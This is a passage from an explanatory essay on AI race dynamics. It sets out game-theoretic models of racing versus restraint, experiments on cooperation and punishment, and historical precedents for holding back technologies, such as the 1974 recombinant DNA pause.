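| It races | 100 × (1 − p) | 60 × (1 − p) |

If p is 0.1, racing is worth 90 when the other side holds back and 54 when the other side races. Holding back is worth 60 and 18 in the same two cases. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 54, though each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two bakers faced.

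If p is 0.5, racing alone is worth only 50, so a rival that expects the other to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the other to race, it will still race, because 30 is better than 10. The game is now a stag hunt with two equilibria, both sides holding back or both racing, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when p passes 0.4, the point at which racing alone is worth 60, the same as when both hold back.

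In a stag hunt, holding back can be a rival's better choice even if it isn't certain the other side will do the same. When p is 0.5, holding back is better if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. When p is 0.7, that threshold falls to about 29%.

However, a high risk of disaster does not usually make it worthwhile to hold back once a rival is racing. The rival's race endangers both sides, so the side that holds back still faces the risk and gives up its chance of winning. Holding back makes sense only if a second racer would make disaster much more likely. If a lone race has a 0.5 chance of disaster, holding back is worth 10, and joining the race is worth less than that only if a second racer raises the chance of disaster above about 0.83.

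This would change if a disaster hurt only the player who took the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses such a game, in which players always develop AI either safely or unsafely. Below a risk of about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, there are two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both are unsafe, as in a stag hunt. Above 0.921, a player does better by being safe even if the other is not. There is therefore more reason for hope if the danger is a crash that would ruin only the careless company than if it is the loss of human control everywhere.

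### One optimist can start a race

Rivals may also disagree about the risk. Suppose p is really 0.5 and one rival knows this, but the other thinks it is 0.1. The optimist believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The pessimist can see this, and its best response is to race too, even though it considers the race terrible. Both then get 30 on average, although they could have had 60.

A pessimist will race as a precaution if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is an optimist, even if the rival is actually a pessimist too. With many rivals, the most optimistic one may decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

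The optimist would still gain from an enforceable agreement, because it expects 60 if both hold back and 54 if both race. But it would cheat if it could do so without penalty. Two pessimists might need only reassurance that the other will hold back, whereas an agreement that includes an optimist needs penalties, or evidence that changes the optimist's mind about the risk.

### Racing to the precipice

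*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Teams in the model cannot decline to build AI and choose only how careful to be.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

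Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

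When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes an 80% risk of disaster, because if it were more careful, the second team would have reason to cut its own safety and overtake it.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
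|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes every case safer except one that was already safe. Adding teams makes these cases more dangerous, but it can make others slightly safer. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

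A more recent model also suggests that having many competitors is dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed.

More surprisingly, teams in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities, because they cannot tell when a race is close. But these teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. The model therefore leaves out a use of information that collective restraint needs, since rivals can hardly keep an agreement without learning what the others are doing.

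### Is universal acceleration the only equilibrium?

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, states the pessimistic view as a theorem. If each party gains more from accelerating than from restraint whatever the others do, and everyone would be better off if all held back, then universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. Computer proof checkers have verified the theorem, but it assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and people disagree about whether AI development is one.

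Dasdan argues that AI probably meets the conditions. A developer gains a large lead by accelerating if the others hold back, and becomes obsolete if it holds back while they accelerate. He also has to show that everyone would prefer universal restraint, including a developer that expects to win. He argues that even winning could be worth less than nothing, because the winner might deploy an unsafe system.

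The more dangerous a race is, the more everyone gains from universal restraint, but the less anyone gains by racing alone. In the worked example, both conditions hold only when p is above 0 and below 0.4. They could hold at higher risks if a lone racer, being less hurried, were much safer than several racing at once. Dasdan acknowledges that his argument about payoffs is informal and that AI may instead be a problem of trust. He notes that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some parameter values.

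The theorem applies more convincingly to gradual disempowerment than to superintelligence, which might be so dangerous that a developer would be afraid to build it even if no one else did. A single firm has no similar reason to fear replacing its staff with AI. Suppose 1,000 firms can each do this, and each firm that does gains 10 but costs the firms 30 in total, perhaps because people have less to spend. If the loss falls evenly on all the firms, its own share is only 0.03, so it gains by automating whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 automate, each gains 10 and loses 30.

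Dasdan's own formal model is of this kind. Firms whose workers become more productive can either shorten working hours or produce more and take customers from their rivals. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is for every firm to expand, although the firms and their workers would all be better off with shorter hours. He offers this as one reason the 15-hour working week that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 has not arrived.

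### When rivals can respond

Even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if the same rivals meet repeatedly. Suppose the rivals in the worked example face the same choice every year, and hold back until one notices the other cheating, then race for good. If p is 0.1, a rival that cheats gains 30 that year and loses 6 in every later year. By Dasdan's formula, cheating doesn't pay if each rival values next year's payoff at least 83% as much as this year's. If cheating has only a 50% chance of being caught each year, that threshold rises to 91%. If p is 0.3, the two thresholds are only 36% and 53%, because a rival gains less by cheating and loses more in a race.

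The calculation assumes that the victim is still able to respond the following year, unlike the loser among Fearon's gunslingers.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing AI, each of which can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety work advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than racing. When the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's AI improves.

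In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety work. There are two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A racing firm's AI improves faster than safety work by 1 − g. When both firms race, each one's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress offsets part of the gain. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. Between the thresholds, both firms would therefore be better off if both paced, but neither wants to slow down alone, as in a stag hunt.

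Below the lower threshold, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the risk. They have no collective action problem with each other, so an agreement between them would not help. Racing can still harm everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Slowing them down would require a law or a large enough liability.

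Faster safety work makes pacing easier in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping pace with safety work. Research that only made reckless development less deadly could have the opposite effect. In the worked example, reducing p from 0.5 to 0.3 turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals that had trusted each other to hold back and got 60 each might then race and get 42 each.

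Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its best system for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Between the thresholds, pacing may last only if this period of secrecy is short enough.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding because the models concern different uses of information. In a single race that nobody can stop, learning that a rival is close behind is a reason to take more risks. When the parties can respond to each other, information lets them catch cheating early, which gives each party a reason not to cheat. An agreement may therefore need inspectors who can confirm that a rival is keeping to a limit without revealing exactly how capable its systems are.

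Fudenberg and Koh describe a 2022 study by Stafford and colleagues, including Trager and Dafoe, of a race in which waiting lets the parties learn more about a risky technology before using it. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined how incomplete information about rivals of unequal capability affects spending on safety. Both kinds of uncertainty matter for AI, because a developer can be wrong about how strong its rival is and how dangerous its own system is.

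### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a self-interested state to pause superintelligence development. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

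For two equally capable states, their formulas give these minimum values of C:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, if C is below 1.6, both states race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that pauses alone still has about an 18% chance of winning, and would then win safely, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

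Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and the other values are those in the top row. The stronger state would pause even against a racing rival if C were above about 1.4, but the weaker state would need C to be above about 3.6 to pause alongside the stronger one. If C were 2, the stronger state would pause and the weaker one would race. An offer to share the benefits might then encourage restraint more than another warning about the dangers, because it would reduce what the weaker state loses by coming second.

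In this model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. A pause is therefore closer to pacing than to a permanent ban, which would deny both states the prize. A state might accept a pause but reject a ban.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are really reasons to hold back. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might start a war to stop the United States from building it, losing control of it would be disastrous, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

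They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. But this result depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth little.

In another of their examples, which is much less reassuring, an American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would too. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends heavily on the other dangers of racing. If building superintelligence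 also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of building would be about 23.5%, and the government would do better to hold back.

### Are the rivals racing already?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Their argument is informal and doesn't use a model. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and say that most talk of a race comes from Americans. They fear that this talk could provoke a real race, in which the United States might lose, start a war or help to create an AI that nobody controls.

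A stag hunt shows how this could happen. In the worked example with p at 0.5, a government that is 80% confident of its rival's restraint will hold back. If the rival's speeches about winning reduce that confidence to 60%, the government will race, even though the technology is no more tempting than before.

Rendall and colleagues' evidence about the US and Chinese governments is suggestive but not strong. They point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, which a government bent on winning would have reason to avoid. But it might want to win and still give in to companies that want to sell chips. China's lack of public commitment is also weak evidence of what its companies are building. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that the least cautious developer could determine the outcome, and cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects on artificial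 general intelligence in 37 countries. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. The worked example assigns 20 to the loser of a race and 0 to everyone after a disaster, so a disaster is only slightly worse than losing. If a disaster were worth −300, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 10%, not 40%. At −700, it would stop being worthwhile at 5%. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone who accepts that estimate could consistently see the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how bad they think a disaster would be.

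Some leaders might think losing is nearly as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues illustrate this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but much of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. These show concern without showing what anyone would give up. We would learn more from seeing a government accept a delay that hurt its interests, or refuse one after its own experts had warned that the risk was high.

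The value of winning is easier to study. If followers quickly copy the leader's systems, winning is worth less. If a lone racer in the worked example got 80 instead of 100, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 25%. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose releases in early 2025 suggested that a lead in AI can be short-lived. But even a short lead might be worth a great deal if the leader could use it to automate AI research or disable its rivals' projects. Researchers could track how long followers take to catch up and whether that time is growing as AI does more of the research.

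They could also measure how long companies use new systems internally before releasing them, and compare this with how quickly a rival could respond. If a developer could gain a decisive lead in three months but its rivals would take six months to notice, Fudenberg and Koh's reasons for optimism would not apply. Restraint might be possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if rivals would notice within a week.

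These models treat each state or company as a single player that chooses whatever serves it best. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which can make short-term gains more attractive than long-term safety. Decision-makers may also be more trusting, or more competitive, than a player who considers only the payoffs.

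## What experiments and anthropology say about human competitiveness

In experiments, people often cooperate more than a purely self-interested player would, but their cooperation tends to fade unless someone can stop others from exploiting it. Economists usually test this with a public goods game, in which four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24. Each player earns more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do, which makes the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

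### Punishing free-riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds of this game with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the groups changed every round, someone who wanted only money would never pay for this, because any increase in giving would benefit strangers. Many students paid anyway. In the changing groups, players gave an average of 58% of their tokens when punishment was possible, between two and four times as much as when it was not.

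Players who stayed in the same group did better still. Fehr and Gächter's (1999) working paper of the same title reports that 82.5% of them gave everything in the last round if they could punish. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players gave nothing in the last round. The paper also found that free-riding made cooperators angry, which seems to be why they were willing to pay to punish. Some of the aggression that worried Hawking may therefore help people restrain one another.

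However, people sometimes punish players who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29% in Athens to 90% in Boston. In some cities, players punished those who matched or exceeded their own contribution about as harshly as they punished free-riders. Revenge was probably one reason, since players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish such contributors in the next.

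The option to punish raised contributions from about 25% to 71% in Melbourne, but in Athens they were 32% without it and 29% with it. It clearly or probably helped in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police, and does not replace them. With only 16 groups of students, they could not show that weak institutions caused the difference. If they are right, sanctions are likely to work less well between rival states, which have no court or police above them and may treat a justified sanction as an attack.

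Punishment was also cheap in this game. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else, so the others together could cancel a free-rider's gain of 12 tokens by spending only 4. Sanctions against a large economy can cost the countries that impose them far more relative to the loss they inflict.

### When everyone faces the same disaster

In the public goods game, free-riding makes the group poorer but does not ruin it. Milinski and colleagues introduced a game in 2008 that is closer to the situation a dangerous technology creates. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players each start with €40 and give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest of their money,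 depending on the group.

If every player gives an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. So the group clearly gains by reaching the target only when the risk is 90%. Even then, only about half the groups reached it. One group in ten did at a risk of 50%, and none did at 10%. People responded to the danger, but a very high risk and a shared interest in avoiding it were not enough for them to succeed reliably.

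*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in another game of this kind did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication had no effect on committed free-riders, but it helped the more cooperative players keep giving after the group had fallen behind. A summit might likewise do more to reassure governments that already want restraint than to persuade one that does not.

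Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to give. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared groups of ten that had to contribute 150 tokens to avoid a disaster with groups that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Most groups that knew the exact threshold avoided disaster, while those that didn't gave far too little and almost certainly failed.

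Suppose a token costs a player 1 and a disaster costs each player 15. If the group needs exactly 150 tokens to prevent the disaster and the others have given 149, a player who withholds the last one saves 1 and loses 15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more token reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the player, much less than the token costs. If every player reasons this way and withholds tokens, disaster becomes nearly certain.

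Later experiments have found much the same, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, although groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so restraint on AI resembles the harder version of the game, in which the threshold is uncertain. Rivals could agree on a definite limit, such as Aguirre's cap on computing power, but going slightly over it would probably not cause a disaster. So penalties would have to deter developers as a known danger deters players in the experiment.

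### Votes that bind everyone

Those who gain from a technology may not be the ones who suffer if it goes wrong. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would leave something for later players who could never repay them. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. Otherwise, every later group got nothing.

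When players decided individually, most showed restraint, but a greedy minority almost always destroyed the pool within a few generations. When they voted, and everyone had to take the median proposed amount, the pool consistently survived. Voting let the majority restrain the minority and reassured players who would hold back only if others did.

Groups generally failed to save the pool, however, when the vote bound only three of the five players. If those three took 10 each and the other two took 20 each, the total would be 70 and the pool would be gone. To save it, the three would have had to take no more than about 3 each. Laws that slowed AI developers in only some of the leading countries would put those developers in a similar position. But governments can offer rivals money or technology to join an agreement, while the three bound players had no way to bring in the other two.

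People may care more about the future if they expect to live in it. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that players left more for the next generation if they had a 50% chance of being in it. This effect disappeared when they heard a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made players feel part of a large crowd, in which they were less likely to benefit from their own restraint. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from groups of five to whole populations.

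### Forager bands and would-be chiefs

Anthropology provides evidence about restraint where the stakes are life and death. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), by the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm, surveyed reports on 48 small societies. Many had no strong leaders, and Boehm attributed this to group members acting together to keep ambitious individuals down. They ridiculed or disobeyed a man who gave orders, moved away from him, expelled him or, in extreme cases, killed him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people insulted the meat that a successful hunter brought home so that he would not start to think of himself as a chief.

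Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak jointly dominate the strong. In his view, people want to dominate others but also hate being dominated, and the second feeling can restrain the first. If so, collective restraint does not require people to lose their competitive instincts.

The survey relies on ethnographers who were often studying something else, and equality among men did not always extend to women. These bands also had advantages that rival states lack. Everyone knew everyone else, so a bully could hardly hide his behavior. Even the strongest man had to sleep, so a few others with spears could always overpower him. A state or company with a superintelligence might have no such weakness, so its rivals would have to act together before it finished building the system.

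### Loyalty within groups and rivalry between them

A band that controls its own bullies may still fight its neighbours. Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility towards outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how the two traits might have evolved among early humans. Neither was likely to spread by itself, but they could spread together, because groups with many parochial altruists won more conflicts. The simulation shows only that this could have happened.

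More direct evidence shows that people apply norms unequally. In Papua New Guinea, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) let members of two neighbouring groups pay to punish someone who had shared money unfairly. People punished more severely when the victim came from their own group. The anger that sustained cooperation in the Zurich experiments may therefore protect outsiders much less.

People can be loyal to their own group without being hostile to others, though. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) put players into two competing groups of three. Each player could keep some money, spend it to help their own group, or spend it to help their group by the same amount while also hurting the other group. Players spent very little on hurting the other group. This suggests that many people who take part in conflicts between groups mainly want to help their own.

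In a technology race, people may have no way to help their own side without harming the other. An engineer who makes her country's AI better at cyber defence may also make it better at attack, and a rival government cannot easily tell which she intended. If that government speeds up its own work in response, two groups of loyal people can end up in a race that neither wanted.

### Experiments on AI races

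*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a £2 prize but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

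Players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. The share was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In the 90% version, a player who chose the unsafe option 56% of the time and won would have had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their behaviour.

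The best predictor of whether a player would choose the unsafe option was the rival's choice in the previous round. The odds were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen the unsafe option. This fits the finding that people cooperate more readily when others do, although the study cannot establish that one unsafe choice caused the next.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to take risks if both sides had played safe in the previous round, but this result was barely statistically significant, and in some versions of the analysis it was not significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Since a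 setback hurt only the winner, the game could not show whether people would slow down to protect everyone else.

A role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising gives players far more freedom. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. They can negotiate, spy, sign treaties, invest in safety and go to war as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies generally raced, often while assuring governments that they cared about safety. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

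In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted. Yet in at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and many already knew about the risks. These games resemble the thought experiment of replacing the leaders of rival companies and states with more cautious people. The race still continued, which suggests that much of the pressure came from the situation.

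But the designers partly created this situation. The teams had victory conditions, technology moved ahead of policy unless governments acted early, and nobody had to live with the consequences after the last turn. The findings also come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped create the game and filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The exercise is better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often it would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI, or when states started building trust early, and it was probably too late to ask a team for restraint once it was one move from winning.

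### From players to states and companies

Most of these experiments involve a few dollars or euros, so people might behave much worse if they had more to gain. The best evidence on this comes from *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ended with two contestants secretly choosing to split or steal a jackpot. If one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) found that contestants chose to split about half the time, even though the average jackpot was over $20,000. Large stakes therefore don't eliminate cooperation, but the contestants had met and talked, and millions of viewers could watch them cheat, which may have encouraged them to split.

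It probably matters more that states and companies are groups. Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. People tend to trust a rival group less than a rival individual, and group members can give one another an excuse for acting selfishly. A chief executive or president also has duties to shareholders or voters, and may have reached the top by being unusually competitive. But governments can spend years negotiating, hire inspectors and put the consequences of cheating in writing, which players in a laboratory usually can't do.

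The percentages from these games are therefore a poor guide to the chance that the United States and China would keep an agreement. Comparing results under different rules is more useful, because the same kind of people behaved very differently when the rules changed. Hauser's players could preserve the pool when a vote bound everyone, but generally failed when two of them were free to ignore it. That difference would probably be at least as large among rivals who trusted one another less.

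### Would better people help?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think changing the rules will not be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their family, their friends and the near future. They are hardly more upset by a thousand distant deaths than by one, and they feel little responsibility for harm that millions of others also contribute to. These dispositions did limited damage when nobody could kill more than a few people at once. Now a small group might kill millions, and whole populations can change the climate through their everyday activities.

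Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters with these dispositions will choose leaders who ask for large sacrifices. They therefore recommend research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education. They are encouraged by evidence that these traits are partly biological, including experiments in which drugs changed how people treated one another. They admit that the research is at an early stage and may not produce anything useful in time.

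The philosopher John Harris objects that such treatments could take away people's freedom to do wrong, without which doing right would have little value. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone too kind to consider cruelty is no less free than anyone else. Their reply seems right if the treatment only strengthens motives people already have, but less so if it makes some choices impossible.

A kinder person may be kinder mainly to their own side. In some experiments, De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin, a hormone once promoted as a source of trust, increased favouritism towards a person's own group, although many findings about oxytocin have proved hard to repeat. A treatment that made people more loyal to their own group but not to outsiders could worsen rivalry between countries.

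Even a treatment that worked would have to reach nearly everyone who could start a race, because one untreated person could be enough to set it off, as in the unilateralist's curse. The most reckless leaders would be the least likely to volunteer, and a government that could compel them to take it could more easily ban the system itself.

Competitive pressure would affect the drug's use too. A country whose leaders became more trusting could be easier to exploit, so each government might want its rivals' leaders to take the drug first.

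## Whether useful technologies have been held back before

People have often held back technologies worth billions, far more than anyone could win in an experiment. Most of these cases were delays. Where people gave up a technology for good, doing so was usually fairly easy, because the technology was of doubtful use, something else did much the same job, or one ruler could enforce the decision. The table compares eight cases.

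| Case | What holding back cost | Who could go ahead | How cheating might show | Substitute | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different species), 1974 | Months of research | A small field of biologists | Colleagues and journals would notice | Safer experiments | About seven months, then safety rules |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | A weapon of uncertain use | Dozens of states | Poorly, since the work resembles medical research | Nuclear weapons, for some | Still in force, despite a huge secret breach |
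| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | The most powerful weapon known | The United States, and soon others | Mines and large plants | None | It never began |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | A strong deterrent | Dozens of states | Plants, fuel and test explosions | An ally's protection | Over 50 years, with a few new nuclear states |
| CFCs, 1987 | Cheap coolants and sprays | A few large chemical companies, then many smaller ones | Air samples | Other chemicals | Nearly 40 years |
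| Heritable genome editing (changes that a child can pass on), 2018 | Prevention of some inherited diseases | Many laboratories and clinics | A birth could stay secret | Embryo screening, for most couples | So far, with one known offender |
| Mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | Little that anyone has identified | Nobody yet | Unclear | Mirror-image molecules made without bacteria | Two years |
| Guns in Japan, 1600s | Military strength | Lords under one ruler | Control of gunsmiths | Swords and bows | It was never complete |

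### A pause among biologists

In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combination into living bacteria, but he shelved the experiment after another biologist, Bob Pollack, objected. A year later, new methods made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms, which meant that many laboratories might create something dangerous by accident.

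In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes them: giving bacteria a type of drug resistance they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most American research in the field, made similar rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

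*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines possible reasons why the pause worked. The field was small, its leading scientists backed the pause, and many of them feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night of the meeting, a law professor frightened the scientists by explaining who might have to pay if an experiment hurt someone. The scientists produced their recommendations the next day.

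The pause was limited, though, covering a few kinds of experiment for about seven months. Most of the scientists wanted to get back to work. The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody had to decide whether to give up the field for good. Grace doubts that the scientists would have done so on a mere suspicion of serious risk. Several participants admitted that biologists tended to see the danger in other people's experiments and overlook it in their own.

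The safety rules might not have been enough against an extremely dangerous organism. Suppose organisms escape from laboratories once a month and the rules halve that rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the rules halve the harm, but if the first one to escape would destroy civilisation, the rules only delay that by about a month.

Berg came to think that the method would fail in later disputes, arguing in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that economic self-interest and clashes over deeply held values now stood in the way. Business was just entering his own field in the mid-1970s. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, opened in 1976. But Grace reports that companies later followed the rules more strictly than most universities, since they had more money to spend on safety. Commercial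 interest seems to be less of an obstacle to rules about how to do the work than to bans on it.

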